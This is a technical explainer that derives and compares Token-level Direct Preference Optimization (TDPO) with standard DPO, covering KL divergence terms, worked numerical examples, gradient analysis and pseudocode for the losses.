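# Token-Level KL Terms in Direct Preference Optimization

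## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or automated judge preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed TDPO, which adds Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence terms to the DPO loss. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one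 probability distribution is from another, and TDPO computes it over the whole vocabulary at every position of both responses.

### From next-token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the network outputs a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

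The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, which has usually already been trained on example answers.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common testbed for these methods, has about 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. To learn from pairs, one needs a link between the quality of responses and the choices people make. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for pairwise contests. It gives each response a numerical reward r(x, y) and sets

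P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

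### The DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over responses sampled from the policy. The first term is the average reward. The second charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, at a price β. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the charge keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

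This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, of log(π_θ/π_ref), so the whole objective is the average of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimize: the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The partition function Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize equals KL(π_θ || π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

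Nobody can compute π_opt directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the reward of y_w minus the reward of y_l. Both answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both and subtracts away. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can report. Putting the trainable policy in the place of π_opt, and asking it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

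u = β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

L_DPO = −E[log σ(u)]

Each logarithm here is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, and u is the DPO margin.

Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected one's is −3. Then u = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical and u = 0. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the chosen response would then be less probable than when training began.

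The DPO loss also contains no KL penalty, unlike the RLHF objective. The constraint enters only through the reference model's probabilities, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit. Lowering β does not always let the policy move further from the reference model, though that is the usual expectation. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, as expected, but at values below 0.002 the policy barely left the reference model. This happens because β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β makes the training steps very small. Adaptive optimizers hide part of this effect.

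### Forward, reverse and sequential KL

For two distributions p and q over the same vocabulary,

KL(p || q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

KL divergence is never negative, and its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. Its value depends on the order of its arguments. Forward KL here means KL(π_ref || π_θ), which averages over the reference model's distribution. Reverse KL means KL(π_θ || π_ref), which averages over the policy's distribution. The RLHF objective uses reverse KL.

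Suppose there is a single position and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). After some training, the policy gives them (0.85, 0.05, 0.10).

| Token | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Share of forward KL | Share of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.35 | −0.21 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 | +0.54 | −0.09 |
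| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Forward KL is about 0.33 nats and reverse KL about 0.21. The positive part of the forward KL comes from B, which has a probability of 30% under the reference model but only 5% under the policy. The positive part of the reverse KL comes from A, which the policy has made more probable. If the policy's probability for B approached zero, B's term in the forward KL would grow without limit, while its term in the reverse KL would shrink to zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard names, "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. This difference is the basis for the claim, one of TDPO's premises, that a forward KL term protects diversity.

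A response has many positions. The sequential KL adds up the divergences along it:

D(x, y; π_1 || π_2) = Σ_t KL(π_1(·|x, y^<t) || π_2(·|x, y^<t)),

where y^<t stands for the tokens before position t. The response's own tokens serve only as context here. At each position the sum runs over the entire vocabulary, whichever token came next.

DPO uses much less information than this. A response's log-ratio is also a sum over positions, but each position contributes only the log-ratio of the token that appears there. In the table, that is +0.35 if the response continues with A and −1.79 if it continues with B. If the policy's distribution were instead (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) and the response continued with A, the log-ratio would be exactly zero and this position would add nothing to the DPO margin, but the forward KL would rise to 0.41 nats. Two policies can therefore have the same DPO loss and very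 different sequential KLs.

The two quantities are equal on average. The exact KL between two language models is intractable because it is a sum over infinitely many strings. The usual estimate is the average log-ratio (first model over second) of responses sampled from the first model. This estimate is right in expectation but noisy, and it can be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL at that position. Summed over a response, these terms give the sequential KL. The replacement leaves the expectation unchanged and never increases the variance.

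Their result holds for responses sampled from the first model, which for forward KL is the reference model. TDPO evaluates its terms on the responses in the preference dataset, which other models or people may have written. In that case, its sequential KL exactly measures how much the two models disagree along a given response, but does not estimate their overall divergence.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

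DPO treats a whole response as one choice. Describing that choice token by token requires some terms from reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the state deterministically produces the next state. Each action may earn a reward, and the rewards along a response add up to r(x, y).

Q(state, token) is the expected total reward from writing this token now and then letting a given policy finish the response. The value V(state) is the average of Q over the tokens that policy might write, weighted by their probabilities. The advantage, A = Q − V, is how much better a token is than the policy's average choice. If Q is 1 for token A and 0 for B and C, then under the reference probabilities above, V is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by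 the policy's probabilities.

The Q, value and advantage functions depend on which policy finishes the response. Zeng and colleagues use those of the reference model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses those of the optimal policy, with the KL penalty included, and recovers the ordinary DPO loss. In this account, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in value from one state to the next, so DPO already assigns credit to single tokens without an added KL term.

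### Measuring diversity and accuracy

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0.90 nats for the three-token reference model and 0.52 for the trained policy. Predictive entropy applies the idea to sampled responses, and a higher value means the responses are more varied. Papers compute it on different scales, so its values can be used to rank methods only within a single paper. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both trained DPO on the Anthropic dataset with the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and drew 25 responses by nucleus sampling, which restricts each step to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. One paper reports an entropy of 12.25 for DPO and the other 3.196, and neither main text gives a formula. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, report 1.66 for DPO on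 another model and another set of prompts.

The other measures are simpler:

- Self-BLEU scores each response by how many short word sequences it shares with the other responses from the same model. Higher means more repetitive.
- Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as the sample grows, because common words recur, so it only supports comparisons between samples of similar size.
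- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, typically in mathematics or programming. It captures diversity indirectly. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other scores 50% at any k. A model with a 30% chance on each scores 30% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 10, if its attempts are independent.

"Accuracy" has two meanings in this literature, which should not be confused. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it on unseen pairs, with the implicit reward as the score and ties counting half. Other papers compare the raw probabilities, leaving out the reference model. Guessing gives 50%, and models often do little better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn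 Preference Rankings* (2024) reports accuracies below 60% for most leading preference-trained models of its day. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model reached 55.4%.

The second meaning concerns what the model writes, such as whether its solution to a problem is correct. A model can do well in one sense and fail in the other. Razin and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen response traced a closed tour through every point of a graph and the rejected one did not. The model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not generate any valid tours.

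Zeng and colleagues' accuracy figure is most likely a ranking accuracy, because open-ended dialogue has no correct answer to check against. However, they describe it as the accuracy of "generated responses relative to chosen completions", which sounds like the second meaning.

### The problem TDPO addresses

While training with DPO, Zeng and colleagues saw the sequential KL grow faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and they proposed TDPO to correct this. Their loss takes the DPO margin and subtracts β times the amount by which the rejected response's sequential forward KL exceeds the chosen one's. They expected closer control of divergence to improve the trade-off between alignment quality and diversity. The added terms might balance the divergences without making the model's answers better or more varied, so the effects on divergence and on the trade-off need to be tested separately.

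## Deriving a KL term for every token

TDPO derives its KL terms by following the same three steps as DPO's derivation: set up an objective, solve it exactly, and put the solution into the Bradley-Terry model. The difference is that TDPO's objective optimizes over one next token at a time instead of over whole responses.

### The per-token objective

Let s stand for a state and z for a candidate next token. At each state, Zeng and colleagues look for the next-token distribution that maximizes

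E[A_ref(s, z)] − β KL(π_θ(·|s) || π_ref(·|s)),

where the expectation runs over tokens z drawn from the policy. A_ref is the advantage function of the reference model. The penalty is a reverse KL, as in RLHF.

The objective follows the pattern of trust region policy optimization, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy that maximizes the objective has an expected reward at least as high as the reference model's. The gap in expected reward between a new policy and the reference model equals the average total of the reference model's advantages along the new policy's responses, so the gap can't be negative if the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state. The maximizing policy meets this condition because copying the reference model scores zero on the objective, so the best distribution scores at least zero. Its average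 advantage is therefore at least as large as the KL penalty, which is never negative.

Before TDPO, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this objective in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* to steer a frozen model while it generates text. They train a separate scorer to predict the reward a partial response will receive once the frozen model completes it, then add a multiple of the scores to the model's logits at each token. TDPO aims to train the same distribution into the policy's weights using preference pairs.

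The solution has the same form as DPO's, for a single state:

π_tok(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(Q_ref(s, z)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(Q_ref(s, z)/β).

Q_ref can stand in for the advantage here because the two differ by V_ref(s), which is the same for every token and disappears when the probabilities are normalized. Z(s) sums over the vocabulary, a far smaller set than all possible responses. The difficulty is Q_ref, which depends on an unknown reward and on every way the reference model might continue. As in DPO, the way around this is to solve for the unknown quantity:

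Q_ref(s, z) = β log(π_tok(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) + β log Z(s).

### Bradley-Terry as a difference of advantages

The Bradley-Terry model compares the rewards of whole responses, so the next step is to rewrite those rewards in terms of tokens. Suppose each token earns a reward R(s_t, y^t) and these add up to r(x, y). The next state is deterministic, so Q(s_t, y^t) = R(s_t, y^t) + V(s_{t+1}), and the advantage is

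A(s_t, y^t) = R(s_t, y^t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Adding these up along a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the end-of-text token is zero, which leaves

Σ_t A(s_t, y^t) = r(x, y) − V(x).

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) subtracts away in the comparison:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(Σ_t A(s_t, y_1^t) − Σ_t A(s_t, y_2^t)),

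where each sum runs over the states of its own response. Zeng and colleagues identify this with the regret preference model, in which people judge behavior by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The name fits loosely. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) defines regret as the expected return of the optimal policy minus the return achieved, whereas TDPO's advantages compare each token with the reference model's average choice. The algebra holds for the advantages of any policy, and this is what allows TDPO to use the reference model's.

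### Where the forward KL comes from

Substituting the formula above for Q_ref introduces a β log Z(s) term at every position. DPO has one partition function per prompt, which cancels between the two responses. Here, the two responses pass through different states once their tokens differ, so their partition functions also differ and don't cancel.

They cancel within each response instead. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, z) over the reference model's choices of z. Since Z(s) does not depend on z, averaging leaves it unchanged, and the same β log Z(s) appears in both Q_ref and V_ref. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

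A_ref(s, y^t) = β log(π_tok(y^t|s) / π_ref(y^t|s)) − β Σ_z π_ref(z|s) log(π_tok(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)).

The sum on the right is the average log-ratio under the reference model, which is exactly −KL(π_ref || π_tok). So each token's advantage is β times its log-ratio plus β times the forward KL at that position. Over a whole response,

r(x, y) − V_ref(x) = β log(π_tok(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β D(x, y; π_ref || π_tok),

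where D is the sequential KL.

The objective contains a reverse KL, while the final formula contains a forward one, because the two terms average over different models. The penalty in the objective averages over the policy's token distribution. The KL in the final formula comes from V_ref, which averages over the reference model's token distribution. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a forward KL constraint, but the derivation never imposes a forward KL penalty.

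Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more general result. For any improvement step of this kind, β times the log of the partition function equals the reference model's average score plus β times the forward KL from the reference model to the solution. The score can be a reward, a Q-value or an advantage. For advantages the average is zero, so the forward KL equals the log of the partition function. DPO's partition function also contains a forward KL, but it is computed over whole responses and has one value per prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. TDPO's forward KL remains because it depends on the tokens in each response.

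*From r to Q* uses the same identity to explain why DPO often makes chosen responses less probable. The average log-ratio over the reference model's outputs starts at zero and must be negative once the policy differs from the reference model. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of its outputs, so their log-ratios should fall too.

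### The TDPO1 loss and its assumptions

Putting the trainable policy in the place of π_tok gives the first version of the loss:

δ = β D(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ) − β D(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ)

L_TDPO1 = −E[log σ(u − δ)]

Here u is the DPO margin and δ is the KL difference. Equivalently, DPO scores a response by β times its log-ratio, and TDPO1 scores it by β times the sum of its log-ratio and its sequential forward KL. TDPO2, the second version, reweights δ and applies a stop-gradient to part of it, so its loss no longer follows from this derivation.

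The derivation assumes that token rewards add up to the response's reward. This is a mild assumption, because one can always assign the entire reward to the last token. The advantages are the same however the reward is divided among the tokens.

It also assumes no discounting, so late tokens count as much as early ones. With a discount factor below 1, each token's log-ratio would be weighted by its position. Their sum would no longer equal the log-ratio of the response, and u would no longer be the DPO margin.

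The last assumption is that the policy being trained can replace the optimal one. The identity for r(x, y) − V_ref(x) holds for π_tok, the solution for the true reward, but partway through training the KL terms are computed from the current policy, which may be far from that solution. DPO makes the same replacement, and it is coherent in both methods because every policy is the exact solution for some reward. For DPO that reward is β times the response's log-ratio, and TDPO1 adds β times the sequential forward KL. The TDPO1 reward works because the log-ratio plus the KL averages to zero under the reference model at every position, as an advantage must.

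So both losses fit the same preference model, with the same flexibility, and differ in how they convert a policy into a reward. Given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, they would recover the same differences in reward and predict the same human choices, but produce different policies. Both still treat a preference as a judgment of whole responses, which *TokenRatio*, a paper proposing another token-level method, describes as a limitation.

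### DPO as a token-level method

Zeng and colleagues motivate TDPO partly by saying that DPO evaluates divergence over whole responses, while models generate text token by token. *From r to Q*, which they cite as concurrent work, weakens this motivation because its token-level derivation ends in the ordinary DPO loss.

The two derivations part ways over the value function. TDPO uses the reference model's, while Rafailov and colleagues use the optimal policy's, minus the KL penalties still to come. Their notation folds the reference model's log-probabilities into Q. With those written separately, the equations are

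Q_opt(s, z) = R(s, z) + V_opt(s′)

V_opt(s) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(Q_opt(s, z)/β)

π_opt(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp((Q_opt(s, z) − V_opt(s))/β),

where s′ is the state after writing z. V_opt is known as a soft value. It lies between the reference model's average Q-value and the best available one, and moves toward the best as β shrinks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses an equivalent definition: the soft value is the most that any next-token distribution can achieve in expected Q-value minus β times its reverse KL from the reference model.

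In these equations the value function already is β times the log of the partition function. Rearranging the last line gives

β log(π_opt(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) = R(s, z) + V_opt(s′) − V_opt(s).

The intermediate values cancel along the response as before, leaving

r(x, y) − V_opt(x) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

V_opt(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the DPO margin with no KL term. TDPO has a KL term because its value function is a plain average, and the forward KL accounts for the difference between that average and the log of the partition function.

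Rafailov and colleagues also looked for signs that DPO distinguishes between tokens in practice. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts, with feedback only on whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the token log-ratios, while the values for the other tokens barely changed. This fits the derivation, but it is a handful of examples rather than a measurement.

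### A two-step example

The smallest case in which the two methods differ has a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and responses two tokens long. The reference model chooses each token with probability 0.5, and β = 1. The rewards are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 each for ba and bb.

If the reference model finishes the response, responses that start with *a* earn an average reward of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and those that start with *b* also average 1. Neither first token has an advantage, so TDPO's target probability for *a* is 0.50.

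After a first *a*, the optimal policy would instead usually write a second one and get the reward of 2. The soft value after *a* is log((e² + e⁰)/2) = 1.434, compared with 1 after *b*. The probability of *a* as the first token under DPO's target is therefore e^1.434 / (e^1.434 + e^1) = 0.61.

Both targets give the same probabilities for the second token because no tokens come after it. The probability of a is 0.88 if the first token is a and 0.50 if the first token is b.

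| Response | Reward | Reference | TDPO's target | DPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| First token is a | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

TDPO's identity can be checked on aa. The first token contributes nothing, since the target matches the reference model there. The second token has a log-ratio of log(0.881/0.5) = 0.566. The forward KL at that position is

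0.5 log(0.5/0.881) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.119) = 0.434.

The two add up to 1, which is the reward of 2 minus the reference model's average reward of 1. The KL also equals the log of the partition function, as Zhang's result requires. With advantages of +1 and −1, the partition function is (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.543, and its logarithm is 0.434.

The rewards of aa and ba differ by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model people will prefer aa 73% of the time. At DPO's target, u = 1, which gives the correct prediction. At TDPO's target, u = 0.566 and the KL difference δ is 0 − 0.434 = −0.434, so u − δ = 1, which also gives the correct prediction. Swapping the formulas makes both predictions wrong. At DPO's target, including the KL terms gives 1.434, or 81%, and at TDPO's target, omitting them gives 0.566, or 64%.

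The number 0.434 is also the gap between the two values of starting with a, 1.434 and 1. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves the general result that the optimal Q-function exceeds any other policy's by a discounted sum of forward KLs, from the other policy to the optimal one, over the future states that the other policy would visit. TDPO's target for the first token omits this gap because each token's value is computed as if no later choice will improve.

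### Two targets

Multiplying TDPO's next-token probabilities along a response shows how the two targets differ overall. In the notation used here, Zhang derives

π_tok(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β − D(x, y; π_ref || π_tok)).

DPO's target has the same formula without the D. The two targets are equal only if D is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example, D is 0.434 for the responses that begin with a and zero for those that begin with b, so TDPO's target gives the first pair less probability than DPO's does.

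DPO targets the full optimum of the RLHF objective, while TDPO targets the result of one step of improvement on the reference model. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a step policy mirror descent, and they study what happens when it is repeated with each new policy replacing the old one. TDPO takes only one step because its reference model stays frozen. In their own work, Mudgal and colleagues called the per-token formulation "more restrictive" than the one behind RLHF and DPO.

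It is therefore misleading to call the KL difference a correction to DPO, because DPO's derivation has no gap at either the token or the response level. Adding the KL difference changes the loss's target policy, and the new target scores slightly lower on the RLHF objective. In the example, the reference model scores 1 on that objective, TDPO's target scores 1.217, and DPO's target scores 1.240. The difference of 0.023 between the two targets' scores is β times the reverse KL from TDPO's target to DPO's, a standard identity that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also states.

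With a higher β, DPO's target can match the reverse KL of TDPO's target from the reference model and still have a higher expected reward. In the example, TDPO's target has a KL of 0.164 nats and an expected reward of 1.38, compared with 0.222 and 1.46 for DPO's. Raising β to 1.18 lowers the KL of DPO's target to 0.164, and its expected reward is then 1.40. In general, no policy with the same reverse KL as DPO's target can have a higher expected reward, because DPO's target maximizes reward minus β times KL. Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO training reaches higher rewards than DPO at a low KL. If so, the improvement must come from how training behaves with limited data and limited steps, not from the target.

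The two regret papers argue that DPO lacks a different KL term, starting from the fact that preference data often comes from policies that are far from optimal. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* scores an action by the log of its probability under the optimal policy, minus the forward KL between the policy that produced the data and the optimal one over future states. TDPO1 instead adds its KL term to a response's score. Both terms are forward KLs along a sequence, but they have opposite signs because TDPO1's term comes from a baseline, while the subtracted term measures lost reward. The sign and placement of a per-token KL term therefore depend on which policy's values the derivation starts from.

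### TDPO as DPO with a different prior

A third account puts TDPO in the same family as several other DPO variants. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, replace the reference model in the RLHF objective with a general prior ζ. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the DPO loss with ζ(y) where π_ref(y|x) used to be. They then go through eight published losses and find the prior that reproduces each. For TDPO1 it is

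ζ(y) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(−D(x, y; π_ref || π_θ)).

This agrees with the formula for TDPO's target in the previous subsection. In the example, the prior multiplies the reference probabilities of aa and ab by e^−0.434 = 0.65 and leaves those of ba and bb unchanged. Applying DPO's formula to that prior reproduces the TDPO column of the table. TDPO's prior discounts a response according to how far the policy has moved from the reference model along it, whereas the prior in R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers, discounts a response according to its length.

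The mutual information in the framework comes from optimizing the prior along with the policy, which TDPO does not do. The best prior is then the policy's average output distribution across all prompts, and the KL penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses. TDPO's prior is a different distribution, which Tutunov and colleagues chose so that the losses would match.

Choosing priors this way limits what the unification can establish. The derivation solves for the best policy while holding ζ fixed, but TDPO's ζ contains the policy being trained and changes with every update. According to the paper, its special cases typically use a fixed prior, apart from one iterative method, but TDPO's prior is not fixed. If the prior may depend on the policy, then some prior will reproduce any loss that compares a score for the chosen response with a score for the rejected one. The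 paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that TDPO's prior is a better choice than the plain reference model.

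## How the KL terms change the gradient

The KL difference δ acts on training through the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair, TDPO1's gradient is

∇L_TDPO1 = −σ(−u + δ) (∇u − ∇δ).

DPO's gradient has the same form but without δ. The factor σ(−u + δ) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the model predicts badly get more weight. The bracket sets the direction of the update. Zeng and colleagues expect that if the policy diverges faster on the rejected response than on the chosen one, δ will rise, the pair will get more weight, and the −∇δ term will narrow the gap.

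### Opposite effects on the two responses

Training raises the quantity inside the sigmoid, which for TDPO1 is

u − δ = u + β D(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ) − β D(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ).

The sequential KL for the rejected response has a minus sign, so the KL term limits that divergence. The sequential KL for the chosen response has a plus sign, so the loss falls when the policy moves away from the reference model on chosen responses, even if the move does not make the chosen tokens more probable.

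In the earlier three-token example, a shift to (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) left A's probability unchanged but produced a forward KL of 0.41 nats. That shift adds 0.41β to TDPO1's margin if A is the chosen token, and would subtract the same amount if it occurred on a rejected response.

The plus sign comes from the derivation, where TDPO1 subtracts a baseline, the reference model's average log-ratio, from each token's log-ratio. On a chosen response, training can widen the gap between the two by raising the token's log-ratio or by lowering the average. Lowering the average increases the divergence. Zeng and colleagues point out that this speeds up training, but they preferred stability and blocked this part of the gradient. They kept the corresponding part for rejected responses, where training lowers the token's log-ratio and raises the average, which reduces the divergence.

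### The TDPO2 loss

The second version of the method is

δ_2 = β D(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ) − sg(β D(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ))

L_TDPO2 = −E[log σ(u − α δ_2)],

where sg is the stop-gradient. δ_2 always has the same value as δ, but the gradient computation treats the chosen response's KL as a constant. The parameter α sets the strength of the KL difference relative to the DPO margin. Zeng and colleagues use α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 by default.

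```
for each prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l:
    for y in (y_w, y_l):
        ratio[y] = 0;  kl[y] = 0
        for each position t of y:
            p_ref, p_pol = both models' next-token distributions at t
            ratio[y] += log p_pol[y_t] - log p_ref[y_t]
            kl[y]    += sum over v of p_ref[v] * (log p_ref[v] - log p_pol[v])
    m    = ratio[y_w] - ratio[y_l] - α * (kl[y_l] - stop_gradient(kl[y_w]))
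    loss = -log σ(β * m)
average the loss over the batch and update the policy only
```

Setting α = 1 and removing the stop-gradient gives TDPO1, and setting α = 0 gives DPO. The policy and reference models already compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, but the KL terms require extra memory to hold the full distributions. The PyTorch listing printed in the appendix of Zeng and colleagues' paper omits the sum over positions in their equations.

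The stop-gradient is equivalent to adding a penalty that exactly offsets the unwanted reward:

∇u − α∇δ_2 = (∇u − α∇δ) − αβ ∇D(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ).

In TDPO2, the KL terms no longer encourage divergence from the reference model on the chosen response, but they do not restrain it either. The DPO part of the loss still moves the policy away from the reference model there.

### The gradient with respect to the logits

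The logits show what these terms do to individual tokens. At one position, let z be the vector of logits, y the token that the response contains there, and e_y a vector with 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The log-probability of y is z_y − log Σ_v exp(z_v). The second part is the log of the softmax normalizer, and its gradient is the vector of next-token probabilities, π_θ. So

∇_z log π_θ(y) = e_y − π_θ.

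*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives DPO's logit gradient in the same way. Apart from a constant, the forward KL is −Σ_v π_ref(v) log π_θ(v). Averaging the formula above over the reference model's distribution and changing the sign gives

∇_z KL(π_ref || π_θ) = π_θ − π_ref.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of training a student model to imitate a teacher, reaches the same expression with the student as π_θ and the teacher as π_ref. It also derives the gradient of the reverse KL, which for token v is

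π_θ(v) [log(π_θ(v)/π_ref(v)) − KL(π_θ || π_ref)].

The leading factor π_θ(v) makes the reverse KL gradient weak for tokens the policy has nearly eliminated. Suppose B has a probability of 0.3 under the reference model and the policy has cut it to 0.001, giving (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). A reverse KL penalty pushes B's logit up with a strength of only 0.006, while a forward KL penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.299, which reflects forward KL's "mass-covering" property.

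TDPO1 scores a token by its log-ratio plus the forward KL, so the two gradients add up:

(e_y − π_θ) + (π_θ − π_ref) = e_y − π_ref.

The policy's own probabilities drop out because the log normalizer enters the log-ratio with a minus sign and the KL with a plus sign. What remains of the score is

z_y − Σ_v π_ref(v) z_v + constant,

so TDPO1's margin is a linear function of the logits (though not of the network's weights).

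One of Zhang's reinforcement learning methods uses the same direction as TDPO1, except that the model that generated the data replaces the reference model. The method takes the gradient of a token's log-probability and subtracts the average of that gradient under the generating model. In terms of logits, the result is e_y minus the generating model's distribution.

In TDPO2, the chosen response contributes only DPO's gradient. The rejected response contributes −(e_y − π_θ) from the DPO margin and −α(π_θ − π_ref) from the KL term. The table lists the directions in which gradient descent moves the logits. Each step multiplies these directions by β, the learning rate, and the weight σ(−m), where m is the full margin inside the sigmoid.

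| Method | Position in the chosen response | Position in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | e_y − π_θ | −e_y + π_θ |
| TDPO1 | e_y − π_ref | −e_y + π_ref |
| TDPO2 | e_y − π_θ | −e_y + (1 − α)π_θ + απ_ref |

The entries of each vector sum to zero, so a method adds whatever it takes from the rejected token's logit to the logits of the other tokens. DPO divides this amount in proportion to the policy's current probabilities, so tokens that are already likely receive more. TDPO2 divides part of it in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that DPO's margin does not directly constrain how probability moves among the other outputs, so two policies can improve the loss equally while redistributing probability very differently. The KL term adds a direct constraint on this redistribution.

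The table also shows how the pushes change over training. Under DPO, the push on a chosen token is 1 − π_θ(y), which shrinks as the token approaches certainty. The push on a rejected token also has size 1 − π_θ(y), so it grows as the token becomes less probable. This difference may contribute to the faster divergence that Zeng and colleagues saw on rejected responses. Under TDPO1, both pushes stay at 1 − π_ref(y) throughout training, apart from the shared weight σ(−m). If the reference model gives a chosen token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has raised it to 0.99, DPO pushes the token's logit up by 0.01 and TDPO1 pushes it up by 0.8.

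### Worked numbers

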